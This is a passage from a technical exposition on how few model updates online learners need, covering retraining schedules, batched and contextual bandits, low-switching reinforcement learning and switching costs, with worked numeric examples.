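The retraining times are therefore A, A^(1+α), A^(1+α+α²) and so on. For the last batch to end at T after S retrainings, A has to be

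A = T^((1−α)/(1−α^(S+1))),

and the total loss is at most (S + 1)A. The fully online learner's total is of order T^(1−α). The two exponents differ only through the term α^(S+1), which shrinks by a factor of α with every additional retraining. Once it is about 1/ln T, A is within a constant factor of T^(1−α). This takes about log log T / log(1/α) retrainings. A small change to the dates removes the leftover factor of S + 1.

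For α = ½, the formula gives three retrainings over 3,650 days, after days 79, 707 and 2,112, and four over a billion rounds. If loss falls exactly as 1/√n, the three retrainings give a total loss of 236, compared with 120 for daily retraining and 455 for nine yearly retrainings from an untrained start.

So few retrainings are enough because most of the loss comes late when the curve falls slowly. On a 1/√n curve, each doubling of the time in use adds about 1.4 times as much loss as the previous one, so poor predictions in the early rounds matter little to the total. On a 1/n curve, every doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69, and poor predictions at any stage raise the total noticeably. The three dates above would give a total loss of 90 on a 1/n curve, nine times the daily learner's.

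If a predictor on a 1/n curve is retrained S times, after days τ₁, …, τ_S, its total loss over T days is the sum of the ratios τ₁, τ₂/τ₁, …, T/τ_S, minus S. The ratios multiply to T, so their sum is smallest when they are all equal, which gives a total loss of (S + 1)T^(1/(S+1)) − S. To stay within a constant factor of daily retraining, S has to grow like log T. A single retraining after day 60 gives a total loss of 120. Nine retrainings give 13.7 on the geometric schedule with factor 2.27 and 368 on the calendar schedule. By Qiao and Wu's worst-case measure, however, the same geometric schedule was nearly twice as bad as the calendar schedule.

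The log log T result also requires the curve to follow one power law fairly closely. Sima and colleagues construct a smooth-looking exception that lies between two power laws, n^(−α₁) and n^(−α₂), with both exponents below 1. Their curve is always decreasing and convex. It has S + 1 stretches, each following a steeper power law than the last, joined by straight lines. They chose the lengths so that each stretch adds about the same amount to the fully online learner's loss.

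A learner with S retrainings must go through at least one of these stretches without retraining. In that stretch it keeps the loss it started with while the curve drops, and its total ends up larger than the fully online learner's by a factor of T raised to a power of order 1/S. Keeping that factor down to a power of log T takes at least on the order of log T/log log T retrainings. The doubling theorem still covers this curve, because it never rises. A team that doesn't know its learning curve well would therefore be safer with doubling, which costs only a few more retrainings in practice. (Sima and colleagues also give a rule that estimates an unknown α from observed losses.)

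### A test on handwritten digits

Sima and colleagues tested the α = ½ schedule on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. A network with one hidden layer of 256 units classified each image before training on it, and the total loss was the number of mistakes. They repeated the test for horizons from 100 to 10,000 rounds, using one random ordering of the images. At 10,000 rounds, the scheduled model had made about 3 to 4 times as many mistakes as the full-update baseline, and the ratio was growing slowly.

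That ratio is larger than the theory would suggest. For 10,000 rounds the formula gives three retrainings, after rounds 135, 1,584 and 5,411, which would multiply the total loss by only 2.1 on an exact 1/√n curve.

The two models also differed in how much they trained. The baseline took one gradient step per round on a sample of up to 256 past images, for a total of 10,000 steps. The scheduled model made two passes over all past images at each retraining, or about 60 steps in total at the same batch size. The theory assumes that each retraining finds a rule that fits the data, and two steps on the first 135 images are unlikely to do that. So some of the extra mistakes probably came from too little training, and training to convergence at each retraining would have tested the theorem better.

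### Retraining by the calendar

Most teams retrain on a calendar schedule. The table uses the staircase formula and the two curves to calculate total loss for the ten-year system, which gets one new example a day. Loss is the probability of a mistake, so each total is the expected number of mistakes in 3,650 decisions. An untrained model is always wrong, so L(0) = 1.

| Update every | Loss 1/n, no earlier data | Loss 1/n, one year of earlier data | Loss 1/√n, one year of earlier data |
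|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.8 | 2.40 | 88.5 |
| 7 days | 13.8 | 2.41 | 88.6 |
| 30 days | 35.4 | 2.44 | 89.1 |
| 365 days | 367.8 | 2.93 | 95.9 |

Without earlier data, a model retrained yearly makes 365 mistakes in the first year, before it has learned anything, and only 2.8 over the next nine. If the model starts with a year of data, yearly retraining causes about half a mistake more than daily retraining over the decade. With the slower 1/√n curve, it causes about seven more, an increase of 8%. Retraining every 30 days removes most of this small difference.

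A smaller head start helps less. With 30 days of earlier data and a 1/n curve, the totals are 14.9 for yearly retraining and 4.8 for daily. Most of the gap again comes from the first year, when the yearly model has been trained on only 30 examples. Retraining once during that year, say after a month or two, would remove much of the gap.

Why is the penalty so much smaller than the worst-case factor of √365, or about 19? Suppose that the model starts with n₀ examples. During any batch, the frozen model's loss exceeds that of an up-to-date model by at most the amount the curve falls over the batch. A batch of b rounds therefore adds at most b times that fall. The falls of successive batches add up to the total fall of the curve, so

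Extra loss ≤ b·(L(n₀) − L(n₀ + T)).

On the graph, we can slide all the pieces between the staircase and the curve sideways into a single column of width b without overlap, so the column's area is an upper bound on the extra mistakes. If the curve is convex, the pieces fill at least about half of the column. For yearly retraining with a year's head start, the bound is 0.91 mistakes on the 1/n curve, and the actual extra is 0.53. On the 1/√n curve, the bound is 13.3 and the extra is 7.4. If the predictor starts untrained, the bound is nearly 365 and the extra is 358.

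The bound never exceeds b·L(n₀), no matter how long the system stays in use. On the 1/n curve with a year's head start, retraining yearly instead of daily would add less than one mistake over a century. When the source is fixed, the learner can keep using what it has learned, so later batches add fewer mistakes than the first. In the worst case, by contrast, each year's data can be useless for predicting the next year's, so every batch can add as many mistakes as the first.

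Joulani and colleagues found the same additive pattern for delayed feedback. They cite an earlier result by Mesterharm (2007) that the extra regret is at most of the order of the longest stretch without feedback. For a learner retrained yearly with no earlier data, that stretch is the first year. Training on earlier data first reduces the extra loss further because the model is already fairly accurate when the first wait begins.

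More traffic also helps here, although it didn't in the worst case. With a thousand decisions and a thousand new examples a day, the yearly learner with a year's head start still makes only about 2.93 mistakes in ten years on the 1/n curve. That is out of 3.65 million decisions, so its average loss is a thousandth of what it was at one decision a day.

All these totals assume that the learner receives the correct label after every round, whatever it predicted, so a frozen model collects data as useful as an updated model's.

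## How few updates suffice when the learner must also experiment?

When every arm has a fixed average reward, a learner that times its updates well needs very few. Over a million rounds with two arms, five batches keep worst-case regret to about 1.25 times the fully online rate. But yearly updates are badly timed, because the learner must experiment for a full year before it can act on any result.

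### Data on an arm exist only if the learner tries it

Unlike the predictor in the last section, a bandit learner sees only the result of the arm it chose. For example, a lender that turns down an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. If its model turns down every applicant of a certain kind for a year, the next model has no new data about them, so a mistake about them can persist through any number of retrainings.

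To find out which of two arms is better, the learner has to play the worse one in some rounds. Each of those rounds adds Δ, the gap between the arms' average rewards, to the regret. If the noise in a single reward has a standard deviation of about 1, detecting a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations. A fully online learner therefore has a regret of about 1/Δ, times a logarithmic factor. Regret is largest, at about √T, when the gap is about 1/√T, which is barely detectable in T rounds.

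A batched learner must fix the length of its first batch without knowing the gap Δ. If the gap is large, a long first batch wastes many rounds on an obviously worse arm, but if the gap is small, a short first batch leaves the learner with too little evidence for the much longer batch that follows.

### Explore, then commit

For two arms, Perchet and colleagues analyse a policy called explore-then-commit. The learner uses both arms equally often in each batch before the last, until a test at the end of a batch finds that one arm is better. It then uses only that arm. If there is still no winner when the last batch begins, the learner commits to the arm with the higher average, however weak the evidence. Exploring further would be useless then because there is no later update in which to use the results.

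The test puts a margin of 2√(2 ln(T/s)/s) around each arm's average, where s is the number of times the learner has used that arm. The learner commits to the arm with the higher average only if the two ranges don't overlap. For example, with a million rounds and a first update after round 2,683, the averages must differ by about 0.40. The test is strict because the learner never reverses a commitment, and committing to the wrong arm early can add almost TΔ to the regret.

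With two batches, the only date to choose is the end of the first batch, after n rounds. If the gap is close to 1, exploring adds about n/2 to the regret. If the gap is about 1/√n, the learner has a sizeable chance of picking the wrong arm after n rounds, and would then lose about T/√n over the rest of the horizon. Leaving out constants, the two losses are equal when n = T^(2/3). When T is a million, that means 10,000 rounds of exploration and a regret of about 10,000. A first batch of 1,000 rounds would raise the second loss to about 32,000, and one of 100,000 rounds would raise the first to about 50,000.

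### Three schedules

With more than two batches, the learner usually commits at the first update after it has about 1/Δ² observations, so its regret is roughly Δ times the time of that update. Perchet and colleagues compare three ways of spacing the updates.

With M equal batches over T rounds, the learner first updates at round T/M. It keeps exploring until then, even if one arm is so much better that a few dozen rounds would reveal it. Its regret can therefore exceed the fully online learner's by as much as order T/M.

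With M batches over T rounds, a geometric schedule can use a growth factor of roughly T^(1/M). Whatever the gap, the learner then waits at most about T^(1/M) times as long as it needs to, so its regret is at most about T^(1/M) times the fully online regret for that gap. With five batches and a million rounds, the factor is about 16.

The minimax schedule makes the worst regret the same in every batch. If the evidence becomes sufficient just after date tⱼ, the gap must be about 1/√tⱼ, and the learner continues to explore until tⱼ₊₁. This costs about tⱼ₊₁/√tⱼ, which equals a constant a if

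tⱼ₊₁ = a√tⱼ, with t₁ = a.

For the last date to be T, a has to be T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))), and the regret is also of order a. Sima and colleagues' schedule for a learning curve that falls as 1/√n follows the same rule, because the error in an average of n results also falls as 1/√n.

The table gives the worst-case regret over all gaps for T = 1,000,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. The fully online figure is 1,000.

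| Batches M | Equal | Geometric | Minimax | Minimax updates after rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,000 | 31,623 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 333,333 | 10,000 | 2,683 | 2,683 and 138,950 |
| 4 | 250,000 | 5,623 | 1,585 | 1,585, 63,096 and 398,107 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 3,981 | 1,250 | 1,250, 44,173, 262,636 and 640,400 |

With M batches, the minimax regret exceeds √T by a factor of T^(1/(2(2^M−1))). Each extra batch roughly halves the exponent, so about log log T batches are enough to match the fully online rate. The geometric schedule needs about log T batches to match it, but has much lower regret when the gap is large. With five batches and a gap of ½, its regret is about 32, while the minimax learner explores for 1,250 rounds and has a regret of about 625. The geometric schedule is therefore the better choice for a team that expects a large gap between the options.

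### Why no policy can do better

The lower bound comes from comparing two possible worlds. In one, arm 1 has an average reward of Δ and arm 2 an average of 0. In the other, the averages are swapped. Rewards have normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. For any rule that guesses which world is real from t observations, the error probabilities in the two worlds add up to at least ½·exp(−tΔ²/2).

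Until the end of batch j, the learner has seen at most tⱼ₋₁ results. In at least one of the worlds, its regret by that date is therefore at least

(Δtⱼ/4)·exp(−tⱼ₋₁Δ²/2).

Setting Δ = 1/√tⱼ₋₁ makes the exponential about 0.61, so the regret is at least of order tⱼ/√tⱼ₋₁. In the first batch the learner has no data, so with Δ = 1 the regret is at least t₁/4. If R is the worst-case regret, then, ignoring constants, t₁ ≤ R, t₂ ≤ R√t₁ ≤ R^(3/2), t₃ ≤ R^(7/4), and so on up to T ≤ R^(2−2^(1−M)). Solving for R gives the rate of the minimax schedule, so no choice of dates or arms can improve on that rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

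The same inequality gives the limit for geometric schedules. Multiplying it by Δ shows that ΔR is at least of order tⱼ/tⱼ₋₁. The ratios t₁, t₂/t₁, …, T/t_{M−1} multiply to T, so at least one is T^(1/M) or more.

### Batches in clinical trials

In clinical trials, waiting for results takes most of the time. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that checked patients for sexually transmitted infections six months after an intervention. Three minimax batches would take 1.5 years. UCB2, a standard bandit algorithm that updates about log T times, could use 56 batches, which would take 28 years.

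They also simulated the policies with five batches and average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. The minimax schedule generally had the lowest regret of the three. With normally distributed rewards and between 10,000 and 40,000 rounds, it also had lower regret than UCB2, which used roughly 50 batches, but UCB2 did better in most other cases. With equal batches, the average regret per round stopped falling once the trial was large, because the learner usually committed after its first batch, which was always a fifth of the participants.

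### More than two arms

Gao and colleagues extend these results to N arms with a policy called batched successive elimination. The learner keeps a list of arms that could still be the best and uses each equally often during a batch. After the batch, it drops every arm whose average is more than √(c ln(NT)/s) below the highest, where s is the number of times it has used each surviving arm and c is a constant. In the last batch, it uses only the arm with the highest average.

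With N arms, T rounds and M batches, regret on the minimax schedule is of order √N·T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))), up to logarithms. For ten arms, a million rounds and four batches, the formula gives about 5,000, compared with 3,162 for a fully online learner. In Gao and colleagues' simulations with three arms and 50,000 rounds, an algorithm with four batches performed nearly as well as a fully online one.

Gao and colleagues prove that letting the learner choose each batch's length when the batch begins, using all earlier results, reduces the best possible worst-case regret by at most a factor of order M². Since M only needs to be about log log T, the improvement is small. For example, with three batches over a million rounds, the minimax dates, 2,683 and 138,950, and the final round can serve as three marks on the timeline. However the learner chooses its batches, either the first batch reaches the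 first mark, or a later batch starts before one mark and reaches the next. The learner starts that batch with too little data to detect a gap of a certain size, and the batch is long enough for such a gap to cause large regret. The learner can't use early results to avoid this, because a gap too small to detect looks the same as no gap.

Flexible batch lengths help more when the gaps are unequal. Esfandiari and colleagues use each surviving arm about T^(i/M) times in batch i, so a batch gets shorter as arms drop out. If the dates were fixed, the surviving arms would share the dropped arms' rounds, and a slightly inferior arm could be used far more often than needed to show that it is inferior. Their regret is of order T^(1/M)·ln(NTM) times the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the inferior arms, whereas Gao and colleagues' bound has N divided by the smallest gap in place of that sum. If the best of ten arms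 has an average of 1, the second has 0.9 and the other eight have 0, the sum is 18 and N divided by the smallest gap is 100.

These policies need to know T in advance. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) removes this requirement. In Thompson sampling, the learner chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Kalkanlı and Özgür divide the rounds into cycles, each ending when the learner picks a different arm from the one it started with. A batch ends when some arm has appeared in, say, twice as many cycles as it had at the last update. The learner can check this without seeing any rewards.

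As the learner becomes more confident, it picks the same arm for longer, so each cycle takes more rounds. Later batches also contain many more cycles. For fixed average rewards, the expected number of batches therefore grows only as log log T, and it never exceeds order N log T. The regret is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, both for each set of gaps and in the worst case, so there is no need to choose between a geometric schedule and a minimax one.

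Most of this work assumes that the learner can store unlimited information between updates. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) limits both memory and the number of batches, and finds a conflict between the two limits.

### When someone else sets the dates

A learner on a calendar schedule can't choose any of these dates. For such cases, Qiao and Wu measure a schedule by comparing each batch with all the data before it. Let

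ρ = the largest value of bⱼ/tⱼ₋₁ over all batches,

with t₀ counted as 1. A large ratio means that the learner has to follow one plan for a long time on the basis of little data.

Their algorithm is successive elimination, except that it ignores an update date unless the number of rounds since its last elimination is at least twice the number between that elimination and the one before it. With yearly updates, it would drop arms after years 1, 3 and 7 and ignore the other six dates. The merged batches have a ratio of at most 4ρ + 2, so skipping dates changes the guarantee only by a constant factor.

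The worst-case regret is at most of order √(ρNT), up to logarithms, and for some schedules this is also a lower bound. If every batch is no longer than all earlier ones combined, as when the update dates are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, ρ is 1 and the learner matches the fully online rate. The delay bounds described earlier are useless for a doubling schedule, because its longest wait is about half the horizon.

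For given gaps, Qiao and Wu prove an upper bound of order ρ²·ln(NT) times the sum of 1/Δᵢ. Their best lower bound has ρ^(3/2) in place of ρ², and they show that their current proof method can't reduce the upper bound's exponent below 7/4. The hard case for the lower bound has N arms and three batches of N, N² and N³ rounds. Two of the arms are nearly tied and much better than the rest.

With 100 arms, for example, the batches have 100, 10,000 and a million rounds. After the first batch, the learner has tried each arm about once and can't tell which two are good, so it has to spread the second batch over all the arms. That gives each arm about 100 trials. If the best two differ by about 0.1, the learner still can't reliably tell them apart, and a wrong choice adds about 100,000 to its regret in the last batch. A fully online learner would have dropped the bad arms early in the second batch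 and used the rest to compare the two good ones.

### The first year is the costly one

With yearly updates, the first ratio is 365, and the later ratios are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on down to 1/9. From the second year on, the learner has at least as many rounds of data as there are rounds until its next update, so the schedule is bad only because of its first batch.

For four arms and 3,650 rounds, √(ρNT) is 2,308. This is far too pessimistic for a calendar schedule, because one bad year can't cost more than 365 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Qiao and Wu's proof also works with the first year counted separately. The total is then at most 365 for the first year plus something of order √(NT), or about 121, for the other nine. (Their matching lower bound doesn't apply here, because it requires the learner to have some data before the batch with the largest ratio.)

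The first year's regret depends on the gap between the two treatments. Suppose that the ten-year system alternates between them at first and then keeps the one with the better average. For the table, suppose also that each result has normal noise with a standard deviation of ½, which is about right for a treatment that works half the time.

| Gap Δ | Regret if it decides after day 365 | Best day to decide | Regret if it decides then |
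|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91 | 38 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 85 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 390 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 37 | 760 | 31 |

A year is close to the ideal length of exploration for a gap of 0.1. If the gap is smaller, the learner can continue the comparison for a second year, and the yearly schedule adds almost no regret. If the gap is larger, the learner must keep giving the worse treatment for months after the results have shown which one is better.

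More traffic makes this worse. At a thousand decisions a day and a gap of 0.3, yearly updating leads to a regret of about 54,750 in the first year, while a learner that could update daily would identify the better arm after one day, with a regret of 150. More traffic didn't raise the yearly predictor's total loss in the last section because it started with a model trained on a year of data. Old records help a bandit learner in the same way only if they include enough results for every arm. Records from a system that always chose the same arm don't help the learner compare the two.

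A few extra updates in the first year would remove most of the penalty. Two updates, after days 7 and 51, would reduce ρ from 365 to 7. Nine updates, after days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256, would reduce it to 1, and the yearly schedule would be adequate after the first year.

### When the right choice depends on the case

Most deployed systems tailor each choice to the case. In a linear contextual bandit, the learner sees d numbers describing each arm before it chooses, for instance how a treatment relates to a patient's age and blood pressure. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights are unknown but the same for every arm, so a result from one arm helps the learner estimate the rewards of the others.

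Han, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found in *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* that the number of batches the learner needs depends on how the contexts are generated. When contexts are random, about log log(T/d²) batches are enough to match the fully online regret of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. The learner can then always choose the arm that looks best, without experimenting deliberately, because the contexts vary enough to provide information about all the weights.

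With three batches, d = 10 and a million rounds, the updates come after about 19,000 and 268,000 rounds, leaving out constants. Before the first update, the learner loses about 1/√d, or 0.32, per round, or about 6,100 in all. The error in its estimated weights then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of results, so it also loses about 6,100 in each of the other two batches. A fully online learner loses about 3,162 over all million rounds. Han and colleagues prove this for normally distributed contexts that are independent across rounds and arms, and they expect it to extend to other sufficiently varied contexts.

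When an adversary picks the contexts, the learner needs far more batches. The adversary can make the contexts in one batch orthogonal to all earlier ones, so that their rewards depend on weights about which the learner has no data. The learner can't correct its guesses until the batch ends. With M batches, its regret is at most of order √(dT) + dT/M, up to logarithms, so about √(dT) batches are enough. Han and colleagues also prove that at least about √T are necessary. Equal batches are best because the longest batch determines the regret.

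For the ten-year system with d = 10, √(dT) is about 191 batches, or an update every 19 days. With random contexts, three batches would give about 1.3 times the regret of the fully online rate, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A hospital that treats the same mix of patients every year is closer to the random case. If it opens a new kind of clinic every January, it is closer to the adversarial case, and with yearly updates the system would repeatedly make decisions for new kinds of patients before learning from them.

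The main drawback of many methods with few updates is their running time. A strictly batched learner has to plan its exploration for the whole batch in advance. The known ways to do this are slow, and the running time of one grows at least as fast as T^d. Yu and Oh avoid this planning by letting the learner pick, between updates, the arms it is most uncertain about given the contexts and actions so far. The learner still updates on rewards only about log log T times, at dates fixed in advance. Its regret is the best possible up to logarithms, whether there are few arms or very many.

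Other methods don't assume a linear model. The algorithm in *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* uses batches that double in length and fits a regression model once per batch, using only that batch's data. It keeps the optimal regret guarantee with 12 batches over 3,650 rounds, or 20 over a million.

Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits*, assume only that each arm's expected reward varies smoothly with the context. Their learner divides the contexts into bins and runs successive elimination in each bin. After every batch, it splits the bins where more than one arm remains into narrower ones. A fully online learner can use bins of a fixed width, but they prove that batched elimination with fixed bins has regret larger by a power of T. With few batches, the bin widths have to match the size of each batch.

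With M batches over T rounds, regret is of order T^((1−γ)/(1−γ^M)), up to logarithms, the same form as for power-law learning curves in the last section. Here γ depends on how smooth the rewards are, how many context variables there are and how often the two arms are nearly tied. It is ⅔ when there is a single context variable, rewards change at a bounded rate, and the arms are within δ of each other in a share of cases proportional to δ. Over a million rounds, the formula gives regret of 3,981 for two batches, 695 for three, 311 for four and 201 for five, against 100 for fully online learning. About log log T batches are still enough to match the fully online rate, but five leave a larger penalty than in the two-arm problem without context. If the learner has few batches and doesn't know how common near-ties are, its regret grows by a further power of T.

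### When actions have lasting consequences

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects the situation in which the learner next decides. For instance, a tutoring system's choice of exercise changes what the student is ready for next. Theorists usually divide the rounds into episodes of H steps and let the learner change its policy between episodes.

For problems with a limited number of states and actions, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, give an algorithm with regret of order √T. It changes its policy on the order of H × states × actions × log log T times, where H is the number of steps per episode. They prove that no algorithm with this regret can use fewer changes, and that even regret growing more slowly than T requires at least about H × states × actions changes, or 800 with 20 steps, 10 states and 4 actions.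 The number of changes grows with T as slowly as in bandits, but the learner has to try every action in every state at every step.

When there are too many states to list, the learner has to generalise across states. *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process* (2021) assumes that d features describe the effects of actions linearly. The number of policy changes is then of order dH times the logarithm of the number of episodes, however many states there are.

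Policies that choose at random among actions can test many options without changing. *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites methods that need only about H policy changes, up to logarithmic factors, including one that uses such random policies. Results that count policy changes often let the learner decide when to make them. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this can be difficult in practice, because a recommendation or education system usually has to run for a while and collect a lot of data before its operators replace the policy. The paper therefore assumes that all deployments collect a large and roughly equal amount of data.

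Even with random policies and large batches, long tasks need more batches than bandits do. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives a lower bound of order H/log_A T + log log T batches for √T regret, where H is the number of steps in an episode and A is the number of actions. The first term reflects how far a learner can get by trial and error within one batch. There are Aᵏ ways to choose k actions in a row, so T trials can cover only sequences of up to about log_A T steps. If one wrong step hides everything after it, as in a combination lock, each batch reveals about that many further steps. With four actions and one 100-step episode a day for ten years, log_A T is about 9, so the first term alone comes to about 11 batches, compared with ten in the yearly schedule.

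## Does it help to choose the moment of each update?

Choosing when to update helps a great deal when the data don't react to the learner and the learner sees the result of every option. In that case, worst-case regret with S updates falls in proportion to 1/S instead of 1/√S. A bandit learner, which sees only the result of the option it picks, gains almost nothing, and an adversary that reacts to the learner can cancel the gain.

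Choosing the update dates can help a lot, as the earlier coin-flip example shows. The adversary knows that the learner must update just before 1 January, so it sets each year's losses by a coin flip on that day, and the learner's expected total loss is zero. If the learner can instead make its nine updates on any days it likes, it can start at one end of the interval and move to the other end after any losing day. When the coin goes against it, it loses 1 on 1 January and gains 1 a day from 2 January. Its expected total loss over ten years is then about −3,640, and it uses only five updates on average.

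### A lazy algorithm for choosing among experts

For the experts problem with N experts and T rounds, Altschuler and Talwar show that a learner needs only about √(T ln N) switches to match the regret of one that switches freely, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With sixteen financial advisers and 3,650 days, that is about 100 switches. If the learner is limited to a smaller number of switches, S, the best possible regret is of order (T ln N)/S.

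They build on an algorithm that Kalai and Vempala published in 2005. Before the first day, the learner draws a random head start for each adviser from an exponential distribution with mean 1/ε. Every day it subtracts these same head starts from the advisers' total losses and follows the adviser with the lowest result.

The leader seldom changes because the exponential distribution is memoryless. Whatever head start the current leader needed to be in front, its actual head start exceeds that minimum by at least 1/ε on average. A day's loss is at most 1, so the probability that the leader falls behind on any given day is at most ε. The expected number of switches over T days is therefore at most εT.

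To bound the regret, imagine a learner that could follow tomorrow's leader today. Its expected total loss would exceed the best adviser's by at most (ln N)/ε, because of the head starts. The real learner does worse than this only on days when the leader changes, and by at most 1 each time. So

Regret ≤ εT + (ln N)/ε.

Setting ε = √(ln N/T) gives at most √(T ln N) expected switches and an expected regret of at most 2√(T ln N). To limit the average number of switches to S, the learner sets ε = S/T, and its regret is at most S + T ln N/S. The table compares this bound with the one for Hedge updating on equally spaced dates, for sixteen advisers over ten years.

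| Changes allowed | Regret bound, equal dates | Regret bound, free timing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,359 | 1,133 |
| 25 | 843 | 430 |
| 50 | 602 | 252 |
| 100 | 428 | 201 |

If the learner can switch advisers only nine times, choosing when to switch barely improves the guarantee. An adversary can divide the decade into more blocks than the learner has switches and decide by coin flip which advisers do well in each block. The learner can then avoid only a few of the blocks in which its current adviser does badly.

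These budgets hold only on average, and a hard limit is more difficult to meet. Since the learner draws its head starts only once, an unlucky draw can cause many switches over the whole horizon. Altschuler and Talwar restart the algorithm with new head starts whenever it has used a fixed share of the budget. An unlucky draw then affects only the rounds before the next restart, and the regret rises by at most a logarithmic factor.

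### When the adversary can see the learner's choices

The argument about head starts assumes that the losses don't depend on them. An adversary that sees the learner's past choices can break this assumption. Altschuler and Talwar give an example with two advisers. Each day, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to the adviser whom the investor followed the day before and 0 to the other. From the second day on, she loses 1 on every day that she doesn't switch, so with S switches she loses at least T − 1 − S. The two advisers' losses add up to 1 on each of these days, so the better one loses at most (T − 1)/2. Her regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/2 − S, which is about 1,725 with 100 switches over ten years. Choosing at random doesn't help her, because the adversary only needs to know the previous day's choice.

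A stock market hardly reacts to one small investor, so the lazy algorithm suits her problem. But a spammer can test messages against a filter and see which ones get through.

The trap works because the investor must follow one adviser at a time. If she could divide her money among them, her problem would be online convex optimization, where an adversary that sees her decisions can force a regret of only T/√M when she makes M − 1 changes. Choosing when to make those changes doesn't improve that rate, because Chen and colleagues' adversary can change its loss whenever the learner moves.

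*Lazy OCO* (Sherman and Koren, 2021) shows that choosing when to update helps if the adversary fixes all the losses in advance. With a budget of S changes over T rounds, the regret is then of order T/S, for S up to about √T. Ignoring constants and the effect of dimension, nine freely timed changes over ten years give a regret of about 406, compared with 1,154 for yearly updates. With 60 changes, the regret is about 61 if they are freely timed and 467 if they are evenly spaced.

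Their learner adds random noise to the sum of past losses and picks the point where the result is smallest. After each round, the probability distribution of that point shifts slightly. The learner keeps its old point as often as it can while still giving its decision the correct new distribution. If the noise has standard deviation σ and gradients have norm at most G, it draws a new point with probability at most G/(2σ) each round. For 60 expected changes in 3,650 rounds with G = 1, σ has to be about 30.

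When the losses are drawn from a fixed distribution, Sherman and Koren's method needs only about log T changes to keep its regret within a factor of log T of the fully online regret.

### Bandits gain little from free timing

Unlike an investor who hears from every adviser, a bandit learner has to switch arms to compare them, so a cap on switches also limits what it can learn. Altschuler and Talwar prove that the best regret in adversarial bandits is about T√(N/S), up to logarithmic factors, no matter when the learner switches. A learner that plays one arm per batch, with fixed switching dates, already achieves this.

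The hard case, adapted from earlier work, is a random walk that moves the losses of all arms up and down together, while one arm stays better than the rest by a small, constant amount. A learner that stays on one arm can't tell whether a low loss comes from the arm or from the common movement. It gets useful evidence mainly when it switches, and with S switches it can't detect a gap of about √(N/S). Over T rounds, missing that gap adds about T√(N/S) to its regret.

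The table compares the rates for S changes, leaving out constants and logarithms of T and S.

| Setting | Equal dates | Free timing, losses fixed in advance | Free timing, adversary sees past choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | T√(ln N/S) | T ln N/S | T |
| Convex losses | T/√S | T/S | T/√S |
| Strongly convex losses | T/S | T/S² | T/S |
| Adversarial bandits, one arm per batch | T√(N/S) | T√(N/S) | T |

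The rates in the third column hold until they reach the fully online rate. Sherman and Koren's proof that T/S² is the best possible rate for strongly convex losses applies only to a certain family of algorithms.

When each arm has a fixed average reward, regret falls in steps as the budget grows. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints*, show that the rate depends on

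q = (S − 1)/(N − 1), rounded down.

Trying each of N arms once takes N − 1 switches, so q is roughly the number of times the learner can go through all the arms and still have a switch left. For a fixed number of arms, regret is of order T^(1/(2−2^(−q))), up to logarithmic factors, which is the minimax rate for q + 1 batches with update times fixed in advance.

With four arms, a tour takes three switches. Budgets of seven, eight or nine switches all give a rate of T^(4/7), and a tenth switch reduces it to T^(8/15). Over ten years, that lowers the regret from about 197 to 152, again leaving out constants and logarithms but including the effect of N. Simchi-Levi and Xu also prove that any learner with near-optimal regret needs at least about N log log T switches. Their lower bounds hold for every way of timing the switches, so using the results to choose when to switch doesn't improve the rate.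 The earlier result about adaptive batch lengths led to much the same conclusion.

### Putting a price on each update

Suppose that each update costs c, in the same units as the loss. A learner with equal batches on the unit ball then has a worst-case total of

√(bT) + cT/b.

A longer batch raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = (2c)^(2/3) · T^(1/3).

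For c = 1 and T = 3,650, the best batch length is about 24 days. The regret is then about 299 and the updates cost about 149, for a total of 448. Updating every 30 days is nearly as good, with a total of 453. The total is about 681 for weekly updates, 1,164 for yearly updates and 3,710 for daily updates. Yearly updates would be best if each update cost 58 units of loss, which equals 58 days of the largest possible loss on the unit ball.

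More traffic favours more frequent updates. At a thousand decisions a day, with the price still at 1, the best batch size is 244 decisions, or about six hours of traffic.

At the best batch length, the total is 1.5 · (2c)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which grows faster than the √T regret of a learner with free updates. For experts and convex losses, this faster growth comes from fixing the update dates in advance. If the losses don't react to the lazy algorithm's choices, its regret plus c per switch is at most 2√((1 + c)T ln N). With sixteen advisers and c = 1, that bound is 285 over ten years of daily decisions, compared with 500 for the best equal schedule. At a thousand decisions a day, the totals are about 9,000 and 50,000.

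Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that the T^(2/3) growth is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, for adversarial bandits when each switch adds 1 to the loss. Without this penalty, bandits are about as easy as experts if there are only a few arms. With it, regret for experts is still of order √(T ln N), so the faster growth for bandits comes from having to incur the penalty to get information.

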